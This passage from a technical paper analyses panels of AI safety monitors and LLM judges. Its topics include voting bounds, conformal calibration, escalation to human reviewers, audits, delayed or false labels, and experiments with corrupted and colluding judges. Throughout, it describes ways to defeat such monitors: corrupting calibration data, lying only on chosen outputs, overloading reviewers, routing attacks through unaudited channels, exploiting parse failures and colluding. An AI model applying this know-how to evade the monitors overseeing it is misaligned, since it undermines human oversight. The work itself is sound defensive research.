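So far we have assumed that the attacker always controls the same monitor. With AI monitors, this assumption often makes the operator's problem look easier than it is. As Zanolini points out, which monitors fail depends on the action they check, so an attacker who writes the action can choose which ones to fool.

To allow for this, count how many of all K monitors would miss an unsafe output if left alone. The average is at most Ka. The output still can't pass unless at least K − β − m + 1 of them would miss it, so the bound becomes

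Ka / (K − β − m + 1).

With the same five monitors and m = 3, the miss bound rises from 4% to 5%, and by the same argument the false-block bound rises from 2% to 2.5%.

The 5% is also attainable. If the five monitors form a ring and each pair of neighbors misses a different 1% of unsafe outputs, each monitor misses 2%, because it belongs to two pairs. An attacker who can't switch monitors gets 3% of unsafe outputs through, using the three pairs that don't include the corrupted monitor. An attacker who can switch gets all 5% through by corrupting one of the other three monitors whenever a pair misses an output. This requires knowing in advance which monitors will miss which outputs, perhaps by rehearsing on copies of them.

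Methods that rely on the same monitors staying honest can lose much more coverage. Dubey and colleagues repeated their attack, in which corrupted nodes report low scores during calibration and high scores afterwards, but picked a new pair of nodes to corrupt for every medical exam question. Coverage for their main method fell from its 90% target to 80% with Llama-3.2-3B on one benchmark, and to 71% with Qwen2.5-7B on another. The simplest rule, which they recommend for defending against such attackers, kept 90% coverage in both cases. On the second benchmark, it returned an average of 2.6 of the four possible answers, compared with 1.5 for the main method.

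A more serious threat to the 5% bound is that *a* is an average over unsafe outputs like those used in calibration. An attacker can raise *a* without corrupting any monitors, by searching for outputs that most of them miss.

### Comparison with published bounds

With β = 0, the miss bound reduces to a known result, Ka/(K − m + 1). Gasparin and Ramdas prove that if a combined set keeps every label found in more than a share τ of the individual sets, its error rate is at most α/(1 − τ). Setting τ to (m − 1)/K gives the same formula. For a majority vote of five honest monitors with a = 2%, the bound is 3.3%. Corrupting one monitor adds 0.7 percentage points if it is always the same one, and 1.7 if the attacker can switch between monitors.

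ACon² is at the other end of the range. It requires K − β votes for a label, so a gateway that blocks only when "unsafe" is in the consensus set uses m = K − β. The β corrupted monitors and one mistake by an honest monitor are then enough for a miss. For five monitors with β = 1, the bound is 8%, or 10% against an attacker who switches. Park and colleagues' theorem also gives 10%, because it adds up the five error rates of 2%. The theorem can't be improved for that rule, but using m = 3 halves the bound with the same monitors and attacker.

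With the paper's default of β = 2 for five feeds, the gateway has to allow for two corrupted monitors. The bound goes back up to 10% for an attacker who switches, and is 6% for one who doesn't. The gateway follows the same majority rule in both cases, so an operator can quote 5% if one monitor is corrupted and 10% if two are.

Adding up error rates also requires more calibration data. If five monitors share a total error rate of 1% equally, each gets 0.2%, which requires at least 499 unsafe examples. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova had the same problem when they tried to cover all 14 passport requirements at once. They needed 139 examples of violations for each requirement, but even the most common violation had a median of only 114. As a result, almost every prediction set had to include "violation", and every photo had to be retaken.

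*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (2024) also requires corrupted members to be in the minority, and its method loses more coverage as their share grows. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this method protects the calibration step and the threshold bound protects the vote.

The threshold bound extends to drift because its proof only counts errors. Every miss by the group requires at least K − β − m + 1 misses by honest monitors. If adaptive conformal inference keeps each honest monitor's long-run miss rate at or below a + ε, the group's long-run miss rate is at most the same bound with a + ε in place of a. This requires neither exchangeability nor independence, so the guarantee holds even when a minority of monitors are corrupted and the data drift arbitrarily.

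However, the monitor has to adapt only on unsafe outputs. With a step size of 0.005 and a = 2%, ε is 197/T, where T counts only outputs known to be unsafe. Bringing ε down to one percentage point requires 19,700 known unsafe outputs, or almost 20 million outputs in total if one in 1,000 is unsafe. Even then, the bound at m = 3 is 6%, and all the misses may come in one burst. The operator also needs someone to find and label the unsafe outputs.

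### Sending unclear cases to a person

When five monitors split three to two, ACon² with β = 1 returns an empty set, because neither label has four votes. If the gateway passes these outputs, it is using m = 4, with up to 8% misses and 1.3% false blocks. If it blocks them, it is using m = 2, with up to 2.7% misses and 4% false blocks.

It is better to send them to a person. The gateway then passes an output automatically only if at least four monitors approve it, and blocks one automatically only if at least four flag it. This limits automatic errors to at most 2.7% misses and 1.3% false blocks, the lower figure from each side of the table.

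The reviewer also makes mistakes, but the overall miss bound stays at 2.7% as long as the reviewer misses less than a third of the unsafe outputs sent for review. In every 100 unsafe outputs, the four honest monitors make at most eight misses in total on average. If three monitors miss the same output each time, up to 2.7 outputs pass automatically. If each miss is on a different output, up to eight outputs reach the reviewer, who would have to miss more than a third of them to let more than 2.7 through.

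The main drawback is the time the reviewer must spend, which an attacker can increase. Suppose the gateway handles 10,000 outputs a day, ten of them unsafe. With five honest monitors that err independently, about ten safe outputs a day get two or three flags and go to the reviewer. If one of the five is corrupted and flags everything, a single false alarm by an honest monitor is enough to send a safe output to review, and the number rises to about 390. On average, fewer than one of the day's ten unsafe outputs would be sent for review. A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless outputs for each harmful one may well stop reading carefully.

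A monitor that flags everything is easy to spot, but one that can predict the others' mistakes needs to flag only those 390 or so outputs, about 4% of the safe ones. Its false-alarm rate would be four times the normal 1%, and the operator would notice only by checking each monitor's record against the reviewer's decisions.

Even without an attacker, a small increase in the false-alarm rate can send analysts many more legitimate emails. Bista and colleagues use the example of a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. A false-alarm rate of 1% sends about 500 legitimate emails to analysts, and a rate of 1.5% sends about 750. Their scheme has four levels: clear the email, send it to an analyst, send it to a specialist, or block it automatically but reversibly. At most 0.5% of legitimate emails should reach the last level, but up to 10% may reach an analyst or a higher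 level, which would be nearly 5,000 a day in the same example.

Escalation also lets an operator choose both a and b, since monitors can then answer "can't tell". The gateway has to count these answers carefully. Suppose three honest monitors answer "can't tell" for an unsafe output by returning both labels, while the fourth honest monitor and the corrupted one return only "safe". "Unsafe" has three votes and "safe" has five, so ACon²'s rule with β = 1 returns {safe}. The gateway then passes the output, although only one honest monitor was wrong.

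The remedy is to keep any label that appears in at least β + 1 sets, here two. Both labels are then kept in this example, and the output goes to a person. A corrupted monitor can't add a label alone, and the rule removes a true label only if at least three of the four honest sets exclude it. The bounds of 2.7% and 1.3% on automatic errors therefore hold again, now with a and b that the operator has chosen through class-conditional calibration. With yes-or-no verdicts, this rule sends the same outputs to a person as ACon²'s rule does, though a three-to-two split gives two labels instead of none.

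None of these bounds limits how many outputs the monitors find unclear. A poor monitor can meet both of its targets by answering "can't tell" most of the time, which leaves most of the judging to the reviewer. The limit on the reviewer's share of the misses no longer applies, because an unsafe output can reach the reviewer even if no honest monitor made a mistake.

Knowing why a case is unclear would help the reviewer. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons. An empty set suggests that the output is unlike anything in the calibration data, while a set with both labels suggests that it resembles both classes. An empty set might be an early sign of drift or a new kind of attack.

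They also show that clear verdicts can be less reliable than the coverage target suggests. An empty set is always an error and a set with both labels never is, so the error rate among single-label sets is

(α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets).

Suppose a monitor's sets miss the true label 2% of the time. If no set is empty and half contain both labels, then 4% of the monitor's clear verdicts are wrong.

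The passport study shows roughly what escalation achieves in practice. With class-conditional calibration at a 90% target, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova's system asked for a new photo in 10.4% of its decisions, 6% because the set was empty and 4% because it contained both labels. It accepted 3.9% of violations, compared with 6.3% for the same classifier without the option to abstain. A conventional rule that abstains when the classifier's confidence is low also accepted 3.9%, with slightly fewer retakes and fewer false alarms (2.7% against 3.9%). Calibration didn't make the decisions more accurate than ordinary tuning did, but it lets the operator set the coverage of violations in advance instead of getting whatever coverage the tuning produces.

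## Missing and corrupted calibration labels

In a price feed, the next quote shows whether the last interval was right. An AI output, such as an email, has no such automatic check, so someone has to decide whether it was unsafe before anyone knows whether the monitors that approved it were wrong. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a monitor's working level after each observed error, so its guarantee assumes that every output is labelled. In practice, a reviewer, who may be a person or a stronger model, reads only some of the outputs, often days later, and may label them wrongly.

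### Reviewing only flagged outputs

An operator with few reviewers will naturally have them read only what the monitors flag. Suppose a monitor adjusts its threshold using unsafe outputs, with a target miss rate of 5% and a step size of γ = 0.01. Each time it flags an unsafe output and a reviewer confirms the flag, the update counts a hit and raises the working level by 0.0005. When the monitor approves an unsafe output, no reviewer reads it, so the method never records the miss. The working level can therefore only rise, which keeps loosening the threshold and makes the monitor miss more unsafe outputs.

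If conditions are stable and the true miss rate equals the working level, the monitor misses half of all unsafe outputs by the time about 1,300 unsafe outputs have arrived, and 90% by 4,500. The operator's records show a miss rate of zero throughout. Adapting on safe outputs as well makes the problem worse, because the safe outputs that reviewers see are mostly false alarms, so the cut-off adapted on them also moves toward approving more.

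Running several monitors exposes some misses, because a reviewer who reads an unsafe output that three of five monitors flagged also learns that the other two missed it. But outputs that most monitors miss still pass without review, and those determine the group's miss rate. If four honest monitors all missed the same tenth of unsafe outputs, each would have a perfect record on the reviewed outputs.

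*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) studies a milder case, in which the method receives the true label only if the prediction set contains it. The paper's example is a search tool whose user can point out the right document only if the tool retrieved it. If the user can't find the document, the set must have missed it, so a missing label still counts as an observed error. The method does nearly as well as the best fixed predictor in the long run if the data don't drift, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* extends the approach to data that an adversary chooses. Neither result helps with an email that passed without review, because nearly all such emails are safe and a missing label is therefore no evidence of an error.

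### Random audits

The repair is to review a random sample of the approved outputs too, and to give each audited output more weight the less likely the audit was. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed this for robots that learn from a human expert who only sometimes gives feedback. If a reviewer reads output t with probability p(t), the update after a review is

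α(t+1) = α(t) + (γ/p(t)) × (α − err(t)),

and without a review the level stays where it is. An output with a 1% chance of review counts a hundred times when a reviewer does read it, so the average step is the same as if reviewers had read everything.

The weights matter a great deal when reviewers read flagged and approved outputs at different rates. Suppose they read everything flagged and 1% of the rest. With weights, the level settles at a true miss rate of 5%. Without weights, it settles when 5% of the unsafe outputs reviewers find are misses, which means a true miss rate of 84%, because reviewers don't see 99% of the misses.

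Let p_min be the lowest audit probability of any output. The gap between the average miss rate and the target is then at most

(max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ/p_min) / (γT).

Zhao and colleagues state this for every run, but their proof averages over the random audits, so the result holds only in expectation. In *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) state a similar bound in expectation for a method that can also use prior knowledge about the scores. They tested the method on locating devices indoors by signal strength, with labels for 50%, 30% or 10% of the rounds depending on the building. The miss rate converged to its 10% target.

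In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Amazon's share price, the method received 10% of the labels, and its target coverage was 90%. At a medium step size, weighting raised coverage from 87.6% to 90.3% and made the intervals almost three times as wide. This isn't much evidence for the weights themselves, because every price had the same 0.1 chance of a label, and dividing by that chance only made the steps ten times larger.

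Both bounds fail if any output has no chance of being audited. An operator who never audits emails between colleagues has p_min = 0, and an attacker who finds out can send everything through those emails. The operator should therefore choose which outputs to audit at random, after they are written, so that nobody can write an email to avoid an audit.

Skalse and colleagues, whose safety monitor saw about 5% of the true labels, assume an even stricter setting. For each output, the system either uses the monitor's decision and never receives the true label, or sends the output to a reviewer instead. Many escalation schemes work like this, but they usually send the reviewer cases where the monitors' verdicts are uncertain, and those labels don't reveal confident mistakes. Skalse and colleagues choose the cases at random, and prove that a more sophisticated choice can't improve the worst-case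 guarantee. Their proof covers any stream of outputs that an adversary fixes in advance, but not an attacker who reacts to the monitor's answers.

### The cost of the labels

Even when reviewers label everything, a tight guarantee requires thousands of unsafe outputs. With γ = 0.01, a 5% target and a starting level of 5%, the worst-case bound is (0.95 + 0.01)/(0.01 × T), or 96/T, where T counts unsafe outputs. To guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target, T must be at least 9,600. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers must read 9.6 million outputs to find that many. At a minute per output, the reading would take one person about 80 years of full-time work. A gateway that handles 10,000 outputs a day would need more than two and a half years to produce them.

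Much of this comes from allowing for arbitrary drift. An operator who only wanted to measure a steady 5% miss rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would need about 1,800 labelled unsafe outputs.

Putting different audit rates into Zhao and colleagues' bound suggests that audits are far cheaper. The table assumes the same audit rate for every output and one unsafe output in 1,000:

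| Share audited | Step size γ | Unsafe outputs needed | Outputs that reviewers read | Fall in the level after one audited miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 9,600 | 9.6 million | 0.0095 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,500 | 1.05 million | 0.095 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 19,500 | 195,000 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 960,000 | 9.6 million | 0.0095 |

Reviewers read fewer outputs only because the steps are larger. In the third row, a single audited miss lowers the level from 0.05 to −0.9. Every prediction set then contains "unsafe" for roughly the next 1,800 unsafe outputs, or about 1.8 million outputs in total. The average comes out right because the monitor is useless for long stretches. With steps as small as in the first row, reviewers again have to read 9.6 million outputs.

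The third row also relies on only about 195 labelled unsafe outputs, so the average miss rate in a single run would typically differ from its expected value by about 1.6 percentage points by chance.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem also requires a lot of data. With 32 possible thresholds, reducing its error term to one percentage point takes about 105 million outputs, of which reviewers must read 223,000. The theorem gives no useful limit on misses among the rare unsafe outputs because it covers all outputs together.

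The operator can get labels more easily by planting known attacks in the stream. These need no reviewer because the operator wrote them, and planting 9,600 is quite feasible. The guarantee then covers only attacks like the planted ones, and real attackers may do something the operator did not think of.

### Late labels

Some labels arrive only after the monitor has judged many more outputs. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, handle a fixed delay by splitting the stream. If each label arrives just in time for the tenth unsafe output after its own, they run ten interleaved copies of the adaptive method, each with its own working level. Each copy then gets its label before its next unsafe output, but it receives only a tenth of the data, so their bound is ten times as large. In the example above, a bound of one percentage point would take 96,000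 unsafe outputs.

Most of that burden comes from the splitting. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives a bound for a simpler method that keeps one cut-off and applies each label when it arrives. With scores between 0 and 1, a step size of 0.01 and the same delay, the bound is 110/T, so 11,000 unsafe outputs are enough to bring it down to 0.01. The bound holds for any pattern of delays up to a known maximum, even if misses take longer to label than hits.

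Wang and Simeone mainly address the limit on how many cases a review team can keep open. Their method chooses at random which cases to follow and for how long, and weights the labels that arrive to make up for those it loses. With room for c open cases and a longest delay of d, the gap from the target shrinks roughly as (d/T)^(c/(c+1)), compared with d/T when there is no limit. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, the rate is about 0.03 with one open case, 0.006 with three, and 0.001 without a limit. About seven open cases would match the unlimited rate up to a constant, so a small team loses little as long as it chooses cases at random.

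A delay also makes the method overcorrect. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that the method can issue several more predictions before anyone observes the effect of a correction. Suppose a new attack gets ten outputs past the monitor, and the ten labels arrive together. The level falls from 0.05 to −0.045, and every set contains "unsafe" until 90 more hits arrive. With immediate labels, the misses would have stopped after six, and 14 hits would have brought the level back to zero.

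Some guarantees require more than a limit on how late labels arrive. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) monitors a calibrated retrieval system for excess errors, and late labels do no harm there as long as the delay does not depend on the outcomes. This condition is likely to fail for AI monitors. A reviewer can confirm a flagged phishing email within the hour, but may learn of a missed one only when somebody reports the theft.

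### One reviewer for every monitor

Labels can also be false. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) bounds how far false labels can move an adaptive method from its target miss rate, α. If a reviewer reports H real misses as hits among T unsafe outputs, the bound grows by (1 + α)H/T. With α = 0.05, hiding 100 misses among 10,000 unsafe outputs raises the bound by 1.05 percentage points.

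A reviewer who hides a constant share of the misses does more harm, because the level settles where the reported miss rate is 5%. The true miss rate is then 10% if the reviewer hides half of the misses, and 50% if the reviewer hides nine in ten.

Careless reviewing has the opposite effect. A reviewer who gets 5% of the reports wrong at random mostly turns hits into misses, because hits are much more common. The reported miss rate then reaches 5% even if the monitor misses nothing, so the method enlarges the sets until all of them contain "unsafe". Wang and colleagues also saw sets grow in image classification as they raised the error probability.

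This problem is severe when attacks are rare. If one output in 1,000 is unsafe and a reviewer wrongly labels one safe output in 1,000 as unsafe, about half of the "unsafe" labels are false. The monitor correctly approved nearly all of those mislabeled outputs, but the update counts these approvals as misses. To keep false labels below 5% of the "unsafe" labels, the reviewer must mislabel fewer than one safe output in 19,000. A second review of every apparent miss would probably be worth the effort.

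Wang and colleagues offer two fixes. The first is to ignore a report when the cut-off already determines the answer, since a set that contains every label can't have missed. With random errors, this at least halves the error term that doesn't shrink with time. The second is to issue some full and some empty sets on purpose, for which the right report is known, and use the replies to estimate how often reports are false. With random errors, the miss rate then converges to its target. A dishonest reviewer could defeat this by answering truthfully when a set is full or empty and lying otherwise. For AI monitors, it would be better to mix outputs with known labels into the reviewer's queue, where they look like any others.

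ACon² limits the damage from false labels because it learns each feed's interval only from that feed's own quotes. According to Park and colleagues, an attacker who manipulates one market may ruin that market's interval, but the other intervals never use those quotes. The corruption budget β already allows for the ruined feed.

AI monitors usually share a reviewer, so one false label can miscalibrate all of them. In the earlier example, one of five monitors is corrupted, blocking an output takes three flags, and each honest monitor is calibrated to miss 2% of unsafe outputs, which gives the group a miss bound of 4%. If the reviewer hides half of the misses, each honest monitor's miss rate rises to 4% and the group's bound to 8%. If the reviewer hides nine in ten, the group's bound rises to 40%. The attacker has corrupted no additional monitor, so β is still 1 and the theorem appears to apply.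 But the shared reviewer adds a set containing every monitor to the fail-prone system, so no voting rule is both safe and live.

Calibration labels can be corrupted even when no reviewer is malicious. A language model that shares a blind spot with the monitors will label the same unsafe outputs safe, which hides the monitors' most important misses.

If each monitor has its own reviewer, a corrupted reviewer counts as only one corrupted monitor, which keeps the problem within the budget. If each of the five reviewers has to read 9.6 million outputs, the total is 48 million readings. Alternatively, three reviewers could vote on each output, which takes 28.8 million readings. This tolerates one corrupted reviewer if honest reviewers always agree, but they often won't on questions such as whether a reply is harmful.

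### Poisoned calibration sets

An operator who calibrates once on a fixed set of examples is vulnerable to whoever supplied them. *Partial Model Sharing Improves Byzantine Resilience in Federated Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the attacks possible when several parties contribute scores. Very low scores lower the cut-off, so the prediction sets miss the true label too often. Very high scores raise the cut-off and make the sets too large, while random scores add noise.

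An attacker needs far fewer fake examples to shut a monitor down than to get attacks past it. With 99 unsafe examples and a 5% target, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. If 20 of the 99 are fakes with a score of zero, the cut-off becomes the 75th smallest of the 79 genuine scores, and the miss rate rises only to 6.25%. But if just five are fakes with the highest possible score, the cut-off rises to that score and every set contains "unsafe".

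Simple counting gives some protection. If at most r of the examples are fake, the operator can use the score r places further up the list, which is at least as high as the cut-off that clean data would have given. With 199 examples and a 5% target, the usual cut-off is the 190th smallest score, and allowing for five fakes raises it to the 195th. Ten fakes would be too many, because there is no 200th score. Some methods certify prediction sets against a limited amount of poisoning, and Dubey and colleagues cite Scholten and Günnemann (2025) as an example.

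*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* deals with organisations, such as hospitals, that calibrate a model together without sharing their data. Each one reports statistics about its own calibration scores, and a malicious minority may report anything. The method, Rob-FCP, keeps coverage asymptotically close to the target and estimates how many participants are malicious, a number that most theorems require the operator to supply. The tests used five datasets, some medical, with several kinds of attack and different shares of malicious participants. Rob-FCP could suit companies that want to pool their records of attacks, but it doesn't stop a participant from lying later when judging a new output.

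Dubey and colleagues' method for question answering covers both stages, as long as the same nodes stay honest. But the central hub holds the answers to the calibration questions, and the theorem assumes they are correct. Dubey and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned calibration data. Their guarantee therefore protects against corrupted monitors, but the shared reviewer remains a single point of failure.

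### Recalibrate the monitor or count it as corrupted

Other experiments by Dubey and colleagues suggest when a bad monitor counts against the budget. They planted a false claim in the documents that some nodes search, which made those nodes choose the planted wrong answer on 75% to 94% of the questions in one benchmark. When the claim was present during and after calibration, coverage stayed on target, and they prove that such a node needs no budget because calibration has already measured how bad it is. When the documents were truthful during calibration and false afterwards, coverage under plain averaging fell to between 78% and 86%. Their own method, which counts such nodes against the budget, kept coverage at 90% to 91%.

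An operator can also recalibrate a monitor that has drifted if trusted labels from the new conditions are available and the new behavior lasts longer than it takes to collect them. A 2% miss rate requires 49 unsafe examples. Planted attacks could supply these in an afternoon, which is fast enough after a vendor's update. Waiting for real attacks, at ten a day, takes five days even if reviewers read everything.

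El Halabi and Brandt propose comparing the label delay τ with the time L over which past errors remain informative. In their simplest simulated process, the correlation between errors τ apart is e^(−τ/L). If labels take two weeks to arrive and attackers' habits give an L of one week, 14% of the correlation remains by then. When τ/L is large, recalibration corrects for attacks that have already stopped. The ratio predicted performance well in that process but less well in two others, so it is a rough guide.

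Until the new calibration is ready, the operator must decide how to count the monitor. The earlier bound for a group settles this, because it depends on the sum of the honest monitors' miss rates. Of the same five monitors, suppose one is corrupted, three miss 2% of unsafe outputs, and the fifth has drifted. With three flags needed to block, these are the bounds on the group's miss rate:

| Miss rate of the drifted monitor | Bound if it counts as honest | Bound if it counts as corrupted |
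|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Unknown | 53% | 6% |

The operator can still count a monitor that has become slightly worse as honest, using its new rate. If that rate is above 6% or unknown, counting the monitor toward β gives a better guarantee.

If a second monitor drifts, three of the five count as corrupted, which exceeds the budget, and no threshold works. One vendor's update can change every monitor built on that vendor's model. An operator with three such monitors should therefore send outputs to a person until at least two of them have been recalibrated. A new jailbreak that fools most of the monitors at once also exceeds the budget, and recalibration can't start until someone has found and labelled the first examples.

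## Experiments on panels of AI judges

The threshold bound depends on how many monitors are corrupted and on how often the honest ones are wrong at the same time. Experiments on panels of language models give some evidence on both. Most of these panels grade replies or answer exam questions instead of blocking unsafe outputs, because people have already checked thousands of answers for those tasks.

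### Averages and medians

A common way to combine a panel's scores is to average them. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) replace the average with the geometric median and call the method RoPoLL. Their judges score several attributes of each reply, so each verdict is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With a single attribute, it is the ordinary median.

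Suppose three judges rate a reply's helpfulness and correctness from 0 to 4. One honest judge gives 2 for both, another gives 3 for both, and a corrupted judge gives 0 for helpfulness and 4 for correctness.

| Rule | Helpfulness | Correctness | Total distance to the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.67 | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| Median of each attribute | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| Geometric median | 2.05 | 2.56 | 4.11 |

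If the right rating is halfway between the honest ones, at 2.5 for both, the geometric median comes closest to it. In an average, a judge pulls the result harder the further away its scores are. In the geometric median, every judge pulls equally hard toward its own scores, and the result is the point where the pulls cancel out.

Acharya and colleagues tested this on 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The judges scored replies from three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has human ratings, from 0 to 4, of five attributes, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings of four attributes, and HelpSteer 3 records which of two replies people preferred. The main tests used panels of three judges. For each judge and each reply, they replaced the real scores with corrupted ones at a fixed rate, from 0% to 50%. They measured the root-mean-square error, which weights large errors heavily.

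| Corruption | What replaces the judge's scores | Error of the average | Error of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 for every attribute | Within about 0.3 of the other rule | Within about 0.3 of the other rule |
| Inverted | The right scores turned upside down | Within about 0.3 of the other rule | Within about 0.3 of the other rule |
| Random extremes | The lowest or highest score, at random for each attribute | About 1.45 | 1.18 |
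| Off the scale | The right scores plus 10, plus noise with extreme outliers | About 4,951 | About 9.2 |

The first two rows cover all corruption rates for one panel. The third row covers HelpSteer 2 at a corruption rate of 30%, and the fourth covers it at 40%.

The last row shows the most dramatic result but is the least useful, because the gateway could stop this kind of corruption altogether by rejecting scores outside the scale, which takes almost no computation. Valid scores on HelpSteer 2 run from 0 to 4, so no two valid sets of five scores are more than 8.9 apart, and with this check even the geometric median's error of 9.2 would be impossible. Taking the median of each attribute worked about as well as the geometric median here.

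Random extremes are a fairer test because every score is valid. The geometric median reduced the error by about 19% with the same three judges, and it also did better than taking the median of each attribute. Acharya and colleagues emphasize that this panel, with 38 billion parameters in total, had a lower error than a single judge with 675 billion, whose error was 1.55. But they had also corrupted 30% of the large judge's scores, and there were no other judges' scores to offset the corrupted ones.

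When corrupted judges returned zeros or inverted scores, the choice of rule made little difference. One reason is that each judge is corrupted independently, so at a rate of 30%, at least two of the three judges are corrupted on 22% of replies. When two judges return zeros, the geometric median is zero, while the average is a third of the honest judge's score.

Averaging is the better rule when errors are random and unbiased. In a control test, Acharya and colleagues replaced some judges' scores with the correct scores plus moderate random noise, and the average did slightly better than either median. All three rules became more accurate as the share of replaced scores grew, evidently because the noisy copies were closer to the truth than the judges' own scores. The geometric median protects against biased scores with only a small loss of accuracy when no corruption is injected. In that case,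 its error was typically about 1% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher.

### How far one judge can move the result

Acharya and colleagues also claim that any corruption gives the average an unbounded bias, however large the panel. In their proof, one corrupted score moves further from the truth as the panel grows, so it soon leaves the bounded scale they assume elsewhere. On a bounded scale, changing one judge's score can move the average of K judges by at most the scale's range divided by K. For scores from 0 to 4, that is 1.33 with three judges and 0.4 with ten. Adding honest judges therefore helps if the number of corrupted ones stays the same.

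The remaining influence can change decisions near the cut-off. Suppose five judges rate an email's danger from 0 to 1, and the gateway blocks it if the average reaches 0.5. One corrupted judge can get an email approved by reporting 0 if the four honest judges' average rating is below 0.625. It can get an email blocked by reporting 1 if their average is at least 0.375.

A corrupted judge can sometimes move a median further than an average. In the earlier example with honest scores of 0.3 and 0.8, the corrupted third judge can set the median anywhere between them, but it can move the average only between 0.37 and 0.70. If both honest judges give 0.9, the corrupted judge can pull the average down to 0.6, while the median stays at 0.9. So the median protects best when honest judges agree, and a gateway could reasonably send an output to a person when they disagree.

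RoPoLL's theorem gives little assurance for small panels. It bounds the geometric median's error with a probability that depends on the number of judges. For three independent judges, that probability is at most 31%. For three judges whose errors are as correlated as those in the study, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the theorem is uninformative for panels of three.

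The experiments also leave out the attack that matters most for a safety monitor. A corrupted judge could grade honestly for months and lie only about the few outputs the attacker wants approved. This would barely change the average error over all replies. If a rule normally has a root-mean-square error of 1.10 but is wrong by the full four points on one reply in 1,000, its error rises only to 1.11, even if those are all of the unsafe replies.

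### Failures that nobody injected

Some judges failed even though nobody had deliberately corrupted them. Judges had to return their scores in a fixed format, and the program that read them recorded zeros whenever it couldn't parse an answer. On average this happened for 0.6% of answers on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of HelpSteer 3, and its failures account for about three quarters of that benchmark's average.

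A default score of zero is harsh when the score measures quality, but when it measures danger, zero would mean "perfectly safe", and anyone who could make a monitor produce garbled text would get its approval. The gateway should instead record the vote as missing and count it against a separate budget for unusable votes, as in He and Yu's theorem on honest mistakes. That budget can't be zero in practice, because if each of five monitors independently returns an unusable answer 3.4% of the time, at least one does so on 16% of outputs.

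Some judges were also consistently more generous than others. For truthfulness, three Claude 4.5 models rated UltraFeedback replies 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than GPT-4 did, while several smaller open-weight models rated them higher by similar amounts. GPT-4's ratings are also a model's opinion, so these differences don't show which judge was right. But they are a good reason to calibrate each monitor's cut-off separately before counting votes.

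### Self-reported confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* tested giving more weight to confident judges, using networks of seven agents that compare answers. Each agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. Six of the seven agents were labeled Byzantine, but they were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini, which made more mistakes but didn't lie about their confidence.

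When the agents stated their confidence in words, the results were mixed. In a network where each agent could see all the others' answers, the average agent's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% on mathematics but only from 26% to 30% on safety questions. When all messages passed through one weak agent, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 17% to 4%.

A trained probe, which estimates confidence from a model's internal activations, did far better, raising accuracy in the fully connected network from 14% to 100% on both tasks. However, each task had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one badly. The starting accuracy of 14% is one in seven, so the probe had to identify the one agent that was right. An operator can use such a probe only on models whose internals are accessible, and an attacker who runs a monitor can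 falsify the probe's readings.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested what happens when an agent does lie. Its corrupted agents replayed a weaker model's answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. The paper's alternative is for the receiver to do the scoring. Each agent uses its own model to judge the answers it receives, drops up to three that score lower than its own, and then revises its answer. The table gives the average agent's accuracy before and after six rounds in fully connected networks of seven:

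| Test | Corrupted agents | Sender reports confidence | Receiver scores answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (100 problems) | 1 | 53% → 42% | 54% → 54% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | 1 | 69% → 14% | 70% → 70% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics contest | 1 | 62% → 0% | 61% → 59% |
| HMMT-25, a harder contest | 3 | 57% → 6% | 57% → 53% |

These results settle the dispute for any panel that may include a liar. Such a panel shouldn't give a vote more weight because the voter claims to be sure. The results are weaker evidence for scoring by the receiver, because the corrupted agents didn't write their answers to persuade the agents that scored them. An overconfident receiver can also reject a correct answer, and the method takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a single round of answers.

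A gateway that just counted the agents' initial votes would have done better on HMMT-25 than one that let them discuss first. The four honest agents all ran GPT-5.6-sol and answered every question correctly before they exchanged any messages, so a majority of the seven initial answers was always right. After six rounds of discussion, the majority was right on 93% of questions. Voting independently also gives a corrupted monitor no chance to influence the honest ones.

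### Colluding judges

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) had evaluator models score competing answers on five criteria. The system combined the scores using the geometric median and returned the answer with the highest combined score. In one worked example, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, one of which came from a corrupted agent. Jo and Park then added colluding evaluators that gave the corrupted answer full marks and every other answer zero. The system chose a correct answer with up to six colluders but chose the corrupted one with seven.

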